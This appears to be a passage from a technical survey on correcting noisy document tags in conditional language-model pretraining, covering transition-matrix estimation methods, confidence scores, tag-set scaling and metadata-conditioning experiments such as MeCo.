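A finer score helps only to the extent that it separates the subtle documents from the good ones. Suppose that 600 good documents score 1, all the blatant ones score 0, and the 30 subtle ones share a score of 0.909 with the other 300 good documents. Weighted training then produces a "good" class with 3.0% subtle text. Tagging every document that scores above one half as "good" would give 3.2%, so the weighting makes almost no difference.

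Giving the model the score as an extra input, as in coherence-aware training, would work better here. A user who asked for a score of 1 would get neither subtle text nor the good text that resembles it.

Real scores have ties of this kind. OpenAI's moderation model, one of the systems that Chance and Chang tested, gave hate scores near zero to many posts that community members considered derogatory and raised scores to many reclaimed uses. Recalibration cannot fix this because it gives documents with the same score the same new score.

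Chance and Chang also tried instructing ShieldGemma, a classifier that takes its policy from the prompt, to allow reclaimed language. The average probability it gave to a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. It made more correct decisions because it had been flagging too much, but Chance and Chang conclude that it did not get better at telling the two uses apart. The larger drop for reclaimed uses suggests that it may have got slightly better at this.

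### Confidence scores for each example

The best-known attempt to use such scores against instance-dependent noise comes from image classification. Berthon, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible*, define the confidence score of an example as the probability that its observed label is correct:

r(x) = P(y = ỹ | ỹ, x)

Na and colleagues note that this is the same kind of probability as their posterior weight. Berthon and colleagues use it to build a separate transition matrix for each example. For an image with observed label i, the diagonal entry is

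T(i, i | x) = r(x) · P(ỹ = i | x) / P(y = i | x)

An ordinary classifier trained on the noisy labels estimates the numerator, and the corrected classifier's latest predictions supply the denominator. The scores don't directly estimate the other diagonal entries, so the method fills those in with class averages. To complete each row, Berthon and colleagues assume that the image affects only how likely an error is, not which wrong class it leads to. They estimate how errors split among the wrong classes from anchor points, which are examples whose true class is almost certain. The classifier then trains with forward correction, using a different matrix for each image.

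The exact version of this matrix is useless for a deterministic tagger. The tagger always gives a particular text the same label, whatever the true class, so all the rows are equal and any prediction fits the observed label perfectly. The method can still work because it uses approximate class averages, which leave the rows unequal. A low confidence score then reduces the influence of a doubtful label.

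Berthon and colleagues' method did work in practice with labels from a deterministic tagger. They trained a classifier on a small clean part of CIFAR-10, labelled the remaining images with its most probable class, and used its calibrated probability as the score. All the methods they compared did well when 25% of the labels were wrong, and theirs did best when 45% were wrong.

They also added random errors to the scores in a small artificial dataset, and accuracy barely fell. This test does not cover the more worrying case, in which a tagger consistently gives high scores to the texts it tags incorrectly.

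Their paper also explains why a common way of detecting wrong labels, which treats the examples with the lowest loss as correctly labelled, can fail when errors cluster. It favours regions where the labels were already clean. In a test with three classes, the selected examples came mostly from the clean region, so the classifier learned little about the rest. A text version might keep standard prose and discard the dialects and topics that the tagger often mislabels.

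### Can an approximate correction still help?

Although no assumption holds exactly, a rough correction may still be better than none when the errors are only partly systematic. Suppose the tagger misses 60% of the subtle documents and 17% of the blatant ones, again 30% overall. If the model can recognise the two types but cannot predict which documents of each type the tagger will miss, the corrected loss reduces bad text under the "good" tag from 3.4% to about 1.5%.

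The GAN and diffusion corrections improved class control by 1.2 to 2.2 points on Clothing1M, which has real labelling errors, and this gives the assumptions some support. Berthon and colleagues trained a classifier on the same dataset using confidence scores and reached 73.4% accuracy, compared with 60.6% for forward correction with a single matrix. Some of this advantage may come from clean labels, because they produced the scores with a classifier trained on the dataset's cleanly labelled images.

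However, Clothing1M is probably an easier case than document tags. Its labels came from the text around each picture on a shopping site, so two nearly identical shirts could receive different labels. Such errors are partly random given the image, and the corrections can use that randomness. A document tagger reads the same words that the language model learns from, so its errors are much less random given the document.

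### One pass over the data

Training on each document only once removes one problem, memorising individual wrong labels, because the model does not train on a document again after learning its tag.

The model still learns any error that follows a pattern. At the example's proportions, a corpus of 100 million documents contains 3 million subtly bad ones, all tagged "good". After training on the first few thousand, the model should predict the same tag for the rest. Methods that rely on most labels being right also fail on these documents, because all of their tags are wrong.

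Rathi and Radford tested whether a strong model can overcome a weak tagger's mistakes by training a large classifier on labels from a much smaller one. The large classifier improved considerably on the smaller one when the labels applied to individual tokens, but it struggled to do so when they applied to whole documents, which is discouraging for document tags.

Developers therefore need information from outside the tagger. In simulated audits by Yue and Vance, a thousand human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false trend in toxicity. Correcting millions of tags is far harder than estimating one trend, but a sample of that size could at least show developers whether the errors follow a pattern that matters.

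## Can the matrix be estimated when the set of tags is open-ended?

The full matrix cannot be estimated for an open-ended set of tags. For a short, fixed list, a developer can estimate T by having people check a few thousand documents. But the number of entries grows with the square of the number of tags, so a list of 1,000 tags requires strong assumptions about which errors occur. Free-text tags have no finite matrix. A simpler noise model, with one error rate for all tags, could still correct some errors in open-ended tags.

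### Counting errors in an audited sample

The most direct method is to have people check a random sample and count how often each clean label received each observed label. This assumes that the sample is representative and the checkers are right. Kaneko et al. and Na et al. both used this method for Clothing1M, with the 25,000 images that have both a clean and an observed label. With 14 classes, T has 182 free entries, because each row must sum to 1. If the images were split equally among the classes, each row would be estimated from about 1,800 images, and the standard error of an entry would be at most 1.2 percentage points.

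Rare classes need larger samples. In the two-tag example, a random sample of 1,000 documents contains about 100 bad ones, so the estimated miss rate of 30% has a standard error of 4.6 points. If the estimate is too high by that amount, the inversion formula for "good" text subtracts about 25% too much. If only 1% of the corpus were bad, the sample would contain about ten bad documents, and the standard error would rise to 14 points.

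The corrected loss for language models uses S, which a developer can estimate directly by sampling separately from the documents with each tag. T is more useful if the developer plans to run the same tagger on other corpora, because S changes with the share of bad documents.

### Estimating T from near-certain examples

Patrini and colleagues developed a two-stage method that needs no clean labels. First, a classifier learns to predict the observed labels. If an image certainly belongs to class y, the true probabilities of its observed labels equal row y of T, so the method looks for one such image, called an anchor point, in each class. For cats, it picks the image with the highest predicted probability of the label "cat" and uses all the classifier's predicted probabilities for that image as the "cat" row. In the second stage, the final model trains with the estimated matrix.

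In the two-tag example, a document that is certainly good has a 95% chance of being tagged "good", and one that is certainly bad has a 30% chance. Every other document falls between these values, so the highest and lowest chances give both rows of T.

The method assumes that each class has an anchor point. If even the documents most likely to be bad had only an 80% chance of being bad, they would get the tag "bad" 57% of the time. The method would then estimate a miss rate of 43% instead of 30%.

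The method also relies on the classifier's output for a single example per class. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) points out that one poor prediction can therefore spoil a whole part of the matrix. Neural networks often give unreliable probabilities, and when the data is high-dimensional, adding examples improves this kind of estimate very slowly.

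### Volume minimisation

VolMinNet, the 2021 method that Na and colleagues also used to clean labels, estimates T without searching for anchor points. The observed-label probabilities of any example are a weighted average of the rows of T, so with three classes, all examples lie inside a triangle whose corners are the three rows. Many larger triangles would also contain the examples, and VolMinNet looks for the smallest one that does.

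Wu and colleagues describe the objective in *DELTA*. The classifier and the matrix train together to minimise

forward-corrected loss + λ · log det T

The determinant measures the volume that the rows enclose, and λ sets how strongly training favours a small volume. The loss term stops the volume from shrinking so far that the matrix can no longer account for the observed labels.

With two tags, the triangle becomes an interval from 0.30 to 0.95, and its length, 0.65, is the determinant of T. The method then needs anchor points too, because only near-certain documents mark the ends of the interval. With three or more classes, examples along the edges can determine where the corners are, even if no example lies at a corner. This is roughly the method's "sufficiently scattered" assumption. The method also requires T to have an inverse.

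### How well do the estimates work?

Na and colleagues tested TDSM on CIFAR-10 at 40% symmetric noise, using a matrix estimated by VolMinNet. Compared with using the true matrix, this slightly improved CW-FID, from 15.92 to 15.83, and overall FID, from 2.43 to 2.32, but GAN-train fell from 62.3 to 61.4.

The estimate was good enough here, but the test was easy, with 5,000 images for each of only ten classes. The test also can't show which matrix was better, because Na and colleagues trained the noisy-label classifier together with the estimated matrix. In their other runs, changes to that classifier alone had shifted CW-FID by almost 2 points.

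Kaneko and colleagues tested the two-stage method on harder cases. The table shows GAN-train scores for their corrected conditional GAN with an estimated matrix. Chance level is 10 on CIFAR-10 and 1 on CIFAR-100.

| Noise rate | CIFAR-10, symmetric | CIFAR-10, asymmetric | CIFAR-100, symmetric | CIFAR-100, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80.7 | 80.5 | 40.1 | 41.7 |
| 0.3 | 78.1 | 79.0 | 32.8 | 39.3 |
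| 0.5 | 77.4 | 75.7 | 31.3 | 20.1 |
| 0.7 | 75.6 | 69.3 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| 0.9 | 15.0 | 65.7 | 1.8 | 3.9 |

On CIFAR-10, the estimated matrix worked well up to a symmetric noise rate of 0.7. On CIFAR-100, the score fell from 31.3 at a rate of 0.5 to chance level at 0.7, and the corrected AC-GAN also collapsed at that rate. Kaneko and colleagues suggest that T is hard to estimate with heavy noise and only 500 images per class, following Patrini and colleagues, who explained similar failures in classifiers the same way. The noise alone probably doesn't explain the failure, because the true matrix's amplification factor at a rate of 0.7 is about 5.6 for a hundred classes and 5.2 for ten.

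The asymmetric scores on CIFAR-100 fell for a different reason. At a noise rate of 0.7, most images with a given label come from the neighbouring class. The image most likely to carry the label also comes from that class, so the program takes its anchor point from the wrong class. The estimated matrix then wrongly shows most labels as correct, so the generator learns the neighbouring class for almost every label.

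The same thing seems to have happened to cats and dogs on CIFAR-10. If the program confuses only those two classes, an otherwise perfect generator would score about 80% with the judge at rates of 0.7 and 0.9, and about 90% at 0.5, where the labels cannot separate cats from dogs. The conditional GAN scored 74.9%, 71.2% and 84.0% at those rates, which is consistent with this if we allow for the judge's mistakes. The corrected GANs recovered cats and dogs at a rate of 0.7 when given the true matrix. An estimate from noisy labels alone cannot do this, because nothing in those labels indicates that most of them are wrong.

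### Learning the matrix with the generator

RCGAN-U, the version of RCGAN for unknown noise, learns a matrix M during GAN training. RCGAN draws one noisy label for each generated image, but a random draw gives no gradient for improving M. Thekumparampil and colleagues therefore have the discriminator score the image x under every label and average the results:

generator loss = Σ_ỹ M(y, ỹ) · loss(x, ỹ) + permutation regulariser

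Matching the noisy data is not enough to determine M, because a generator that produces the noisy mixtures fits equally well when paired with a matrix that has no label noise. The permutation regulariser attaches the classes to the right labels, and it probably also helps to rule out this solution. At 40% symmetric noise, the average penalty with an ideal classifier would be 0.51 for pure cats and 1.55 for the noisy mixture, so training favours clean classes.

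On CIFAR-10, the learned M was still a permuted version of the true matrix. Thekumparampil and colleagues suspected that their linear classifier was too simple for these images. They fixed this by initializing M with 0.2 on the diagonal and about 0.09 everywhere else, which assumes that each class receives its own label most often.

The table compares how often the judge recognised the requested class.

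| Dataset and noise | RCGAN, known matrix | RCGAN-U, learned matrix |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 70% | 97.8% | 99.2% |
| MNIST, 80% | 44.0% | 48.9% |
| MNIST, 87.5% | 11.0% | 21.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 72.4% | 81.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 70.0% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 44.3% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% | 11.1% | 12.6% |

RCGAN-U matched or beat RCGAN in most cases and did much worse only at 60% noise on CIFAR-10. At 20% noise it scored 81.5%, higher than the 75.1% of a GAN trained on clean labels. The regulariser, unlike the learned matrix, can explain this, because it rewards images that are easy to classify. RCGAN did not use the regulariser in these runs, so the comparison understates how much performance drops when T is unknown.

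### Estimators from 2026

De Juan and colleagues replace the single anchor point with a group of examples. For each label j, their main procedure works as follows:

1. A program splits the labelled examples into two halves.
2. A classifier trains on one half to separate the examples labelled j from all others.
3. The program sorts the other half by the classifier's score and accepts the highest-scoring examples, choosing the cutoff at which the share labelled j is largest. It must accept at least a set minimum number.
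4. The shares of all labels among the accepted examples become row j of the matrix.

The classifier only has to rank the examples correctly, which is easier than estimating exact probabilities. De Juan and colleagues prove their simplest error bound for the case where the examples that supply the shares played no part in choosing the cutoff. With K labels and m accepted examples, the error in any entry of the row is then, with probability 1 − δ, at most

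C · (impurity) + √(2 log(K/δ) / m)

The impurity combines the share of accepted examples that would belong to other classes even with the best possible selection and how far the actual selection falls short of the best one. C is 2 divided by a margin, which is the rate at which class j receives label j minus the highest rate at which any other class receives it. This margin must be positive, so the method also fails when most cats are labeled as dogs and most dogs as cats. In the two-tag example, C is about 3.1. With 10,000 accepted documents, the second term is 2.7 percentage points at 95% confidence.

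The procedure above uses the same half of the examples to choose the cutoff and compute the shares, and the bound proved for it is far looser. With 10,000 accepted documents, the second term alone exceeds 100 percentage points, so the bound guarantees nothing. A developer who wants the tighter bound can choose the cutoff on a separate part of the corpus, since more tagged documents are easy to obtain.

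On MNIST and a dataset of printed letters, the error of De Juan and colleagues' method kept falling as the sample grew, while that of the anchor-point method levelled off. They acknowledge that their method requires separate classifiers for each class and may have trouble with rare classes. Their experiments required the program to accept at least 1% of the second half. With 1,000 tags, an average class makes up 0.1% of the corpus, so at least nine-tenths of the accepted documents would belong to other classes. A developer would need a much lower minimum and a correspondingly larger corpus.

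*Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) proposes CANOLA, which trains a model on examples that appear to be clean. It then estimates T using the model's predictions in place of the missing clean labels. This assumes that those examples really are clean and that the model's predictions are also accurate for the rest.

### Why a consistent tagger looks perfect

Without clean labels, these estimators can detect only errors that look random given the example. In the earlier case of blatant and subtle documents, the tagger always tags subtly bad documents as good and randomly tags 5% of good ones as bad. A subtly bad document therefore has a 100% chance of the tag "good", compared with 95% for a good one. The anchor-point method would use a subtly bad document as its clearest example of good text and estimate that the tagger never tags good documents as bad. Blatantly bad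 documents always get the tag "bad", so the estimated matrix would show no tagging errors.

Volume minimisation gives the same answer, since the observed-tag probabilities now run from 0 to 1. For each tag, the selection method of de Juan and colleagues would also find a group of documents that all carry it. CANOLA might do no better, because a program that looks for clean labels would probably keep documents whose tags are easy to predict from the text, including the subtly bad ones.

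If the estimated matrix shows no tagging errors, the corrected loss is the same as ordinary tagged training. For document tags, a developer therefore needs the audited sample, whose clean labels come from people who can disagree with the tagger. An audit would give the correct average matrix here, but correcting with it would still remove almost none of the subtle text from the "good" class.

### From ten tags to a thousand

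A matrix for m tags has m(m − 1) free entries, which is 90 for ten tags, 9,900 for a hundred and 999,000 for a thousand.

Suppose a developer with 1,000 equally common tags audits 100,000 documents, 100 per tag, and the tagger is wrong 30% of the time. That is enough to measure the overall error rate very precisely. But each row of the matrix would have only about 30 errors to cover 999 possible wrong tags, so at least about 969 of those entries would be estimated as zero. If the errors were really spread evenly over all 999, the estimate would wrongly concentrate them on about 30 tags at most. The estimate would be better if each tag were usually confused with only a few others, as in the asymmetric image tests.

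The tighter bound of de Juan and colleagues grows only slowly with the number of tags, but it still limits the error of each entry separately. An error of 4 percentage points matters little on the diagonal but makes an entry of 0.03% meaningless. The developer therefore has to reduce the number of unknowns. The following ways of doing this are derived for tagged pretraining and have not been tested.

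### Attributes that err independently

Many tag sets are combinations of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes, such as "toxic", "contains code" and "written for children", make 1,024 combinations, and a full matrix for these has 1,047,552 free entries. If each attribute errs independently, the probability of an observed combination is a product:

T(a, b) = T₁(a₁, b₁) · T₂(a₂, b₂) · … · T₁₀(a₁₀, b₁₀)

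Each factor is a 2 × 2 matrix with two error rates, so there are only 20 numbers to estimate. One audited sample can supply them all if the checkers judge every attribute and each value is common enough.

The correction does not become equally easy, because the amplification factor for combinations of attributes is the product of the factors for each attribute. The two-tag tagger has a factor of about 1.9, and ten such taggers together have a factor of about 690. If each of the ten were wrong only 5% of the time in both directions, the product would be 2.9. A developer who wants to control one attribute at a time can ignore the other nine and use only that attribute's factor.

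During training, the model also still has to compute the probability of a document under all 1,024 combinations, because that probability does not factor into ten parts even when the errors are independent. Drawing one tag from the posterior weights reduces the computation, but training would still take about 342 times the usual amount.

Independence fails when errors in two attributes share a cause. For example, one language model may tag all ten attributes in the same response, or a badly extracted web page may cause errors in every tagger. Independence also fails when the error rate for one attribute depends on the value of another, as when a toxicity classifier misses more insults in one language than in another.

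Assuming that taggers make independent errors can badly distort the corrected counts, even if each tagger's error rate is right. Suppose 100 documents are both toxic and sexual, and both taggers miss the same 30 but make no other errors. If the errors were independent, only nine documents would be expected to have neither tag, instead of 30. A correction that assumes independence would therefore estimate that 143 documents are both toxic and sexual, −43 are only toxic and −43 are only sexual. The total for each attribute is still correct at 100, but the negative counts are impossible.

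An audit can detect this by comparing the rate at which both taggers are wrong to the product of their individual error rates. The developer could then give that pair its own 4 × 4 matrix with 12 free entries and treat the other eight attributes as independent, for a total of 28 free entries.

### Groups of similar tags

Sometimes a tagger confuses only similar tags. If 1,000 tags form 50 groups of 20 and all errors stay within a group, the matrix has 19,000 free entries. The asymmetric noise on CIFAR-100 has this structure, with 20 groups of five classes, so its matrix has 400 free entries instead of 9,900. Ordered tags can also reduce the number of entries. If a grader with five quality levels is never off by more than one level, the matrix has eight free entries instead of 20.

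Groups also reduce the computation needed for training. Only the 20 tags in a document's group have to be included, so drawing from the posterior weights takes about seven times the usual computation, compared with 334 times for all 1,000 tags. But the groups must match the tagger's mistakes. A keyword classifier may put a travel page about Java under programming, and no grouping by subject would include that error. Adding an error rate from each group to each other group could fix this. It would take 2,450 more entries, and training would then have to include tags outside the document's group.

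A noise model can also use embeddings, vectors that represent the meaning of each tag. For example, it could set

T(i, j) ∝ exp(eᵢ · A eⱼ + bⱼ)

where eᵢ and eⱼ are the vectors for the true and observed tags, A is a matrix that the model learns, and bⱼ allows the tagger to favour some tags overall. With 16 numbers in each vector and 1,000 tags, this has 1,256 parameters. If bⱼ were also a function of the vector, the model could predict error rates for a tag that never appeared in the audit.

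However, tags with nearly identical vectors get nearly identical rows, so the correction cannot separate them. This may be harmless for "biology lesson" and "biology lecture", but it would be serious for "medical advice" and "medical misinformation" if their vectors were close. Similar wording also doesn't guarantee similar use. Castillo and colleagues found almost no match between the settings they chose from written descriptions of their units and the settings they fitted from examples.

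A general low-rank approximation would be worse. Writing T as the product of a 1,000 × 20 matrix and a 20 × 1,000 matrix takes at most 40,000 parameters, but the product has no inverse, so the clean classes could not be recovered.

Merging rare tags into a single "other" tag also shrinks the matrix, but it can create errors that depend on the text. Suppose legal notices and recipes are equally common, and the tagger mislabels 40% of the legal notices and none of the recipes. The merged class would have an error rate of 20%, which is wrong for both. Merging also discards detail the model could have learned from.

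### When a tag is not exactly right

When tags are URLs or free-text descriptions, there is no complete list of possible tags, and a document may have many correct ones. "Technology leader biography" and "profile of an Apple executive" can describe the same page. Using a matrix would require choosing one as the clean label and counting the other as an error.

The table shows five tags that a Wikipedia page might carry. Only the last one puts text in a class where it does not belong.

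| Tag on a Wikipedia page | Relation to the correct tag | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| en.wikipedia.org | Correct | Wikipedia text under its own tag |
| org | Vaguer | A mixture of sites ending in "org", which is what the tag means |
| unknown | Missing | Nothing wrong about any named site |
| 7dsjuj3a-olp0 | A code used for every Wikipedia page | Wikipedia text under another name |
| boards.4chan.org | Wrong | Wikipedia text under the tag of a different site |

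Treating a vaguer tag as an error would make the correction subtract Wikipedia text from the "org" class, where it belongs. A better approach is to treat "org" as a list of candidate sites, like the partial labels that Wu and colleagues studied for images.

The meaning of a missing tag depends on why it is missing. If URLs are missing at random, the untagged documents are representative of the whole corpus. If only documents from small websites lack them, "unknown" comes to mean text from small websites.

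### Language models pretrained with URLs

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* tested several of these cases. Its method, MeCo, puts the website's domain name in front of each document for the first 90% of training and uses plain documents for the last 10%. MeCo does not train the model to predict the domain name, because doing so slightly hurt performance in early tests.

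A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. Each result comes from a single training run, although the researchers estimate that variation between runs is low.

The table shows how the average changed with other kinds of metadata.

| Metadata | Average score |
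|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| Domain names | 56.7 |
| Domain names replaced by random codes | 56.7 |
| Short topics written by a language model | 56.6 |
| Domain names throughout, without the final plain phase | 50.3 |

The random codes were consistent, so all pages from one site still shared a tag. The result suggests that the benchmark gain comes from grouping related documents and does not require meaningful names. It provides little evidence about the effect of wrong tags. Shuffling the URLs among documents would be a different test, because each URL would then precede a random sample of the corpus and an ideal model would learn to ignore it.

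Vaguer tags helped less. Using only the ending of the domain name, such as "org", lost much of the benefit. The researchers also tried keeping only the most common domains, which covered 42% of the documents in one version and 65% in another, and marking the rest "unknown". Neither version matched the full set of domains, so merging rare tags reduces the benefit even when no tag is wrong.

An 8-billion-parameter language model wrote the short topics. This took about 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly as much as pretraining the 1.6-billion-parameter model. The topics worked about as well as domain names, although no one had defined a complete list of topics or a single correct topic for each page.

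The last row of the table shows the effect of missing tags at test time. A model that had always seen a URL in training performed far worse than an ordinary model on benchmarks that supplied none. Including documents without URLs in training fixed this. When they made up 10% of the data throughout training, the average score was 56.4, slightly lower than when they were saved for the end.

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) studied the same problem with artificial text generated by formal grammars. When the prompt was short and had no metadata, models trained with metadata were worse at inferring the hidden properties of the text. With longer prompts, they inferred these properties about as well as models trained without metadata and did better on later tasks. If a tag always gives the source, training puts less pressure on the model to infer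 it from the text. Occasional wrong tags might counteract this by making the model check each tag against the text, but untagged documents train the same skill without contaminating any class.

The MeCo paper also tests unsuitable and invented URLs at generation. On a test of common-sense questions without worked examples, the model scored 60.9 with the URL of a trivia site, 54.7 with no URL and 53.6 with the URL of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. On four such tests, an unsuitable URL lowered scores by 0.6 to 2.9 points compared with no URL. Invented URLs such as "factquizmaster.com" could also improve results. The model can apparently interpret the words in a new tag, and a matrix with a fixed set of rows cannot represent this.

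The Wikipedia URL also made toxic output much rarer, as measured by Detoxify. This is better evidence of control than Korbak and colleagues' toxicity scores, because Detoxify was not used to assign the tags. However, these tests all varied the URL at generation and did not attach wrong URLs to training documents.

### One error rate for all tags

Some wrong tags have nothing to do with the text. A fault in a database, for example, might attach URLs to the wrong pages. Suppose that this happens to a share r of the documents, and that each affected document receives a tag drawn at random from the whole corpus. The documents with tag ỹ then have the distribution

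p(x | observed tag ỹ) = (1 − r) · p(x | true tag ỹ) + r · p(x)

The last term is the distribution of all documents, whatever their tags. The corrected loss is therefore

loss = −log [(1 − r) · p(x | tag) + r · p(x)]

This needs only one error rate and two passes through the model, one with the tag and one without, however many tags exist. It also works for tags that occur only once, although the model can learn little about a tag's meaning from a single document. A model trained on some documents without tags already learns p(x), provided those documents are a random sample and do not come mainly from small websites. If the error rate is 10%, auditing 1,000 documents would estimate it with a standard error of about 1 percentage point.

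Suppose r = 10% and a document tagged as Wikipedia is 100 times less likely under that tag than in the corpus as a whole. The posterior probability that the tag is right is then 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 100), or about 8%, so the document has little influence on what the model learns about Wikipedia.

A topic classifier's errors are seldom this random. If it confuses chemistry with biology but never with sport, p(x) is the wrong background. A developer could replace it with p(x | science), the distribution under a broader tag that covers the likely mistakes. The model would also have to learn the broader tag. For instance, the developer could substitute it for the specific tag on a random share of the documents.

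For free-text descriptions, a second language model could learn the noise from audited pairs by predicting the tagger's description from the correct one. The corrected loss cannot sum over every possible description, so a program would have to propose a few plausible ones for each document. With eight candidates, sampling one according to the posterior weights would take about 3.3 times the usual training computation, plus the computation needed to propose them. If the correct description is not among the eight, the model will still train on that document with a wrong tag.
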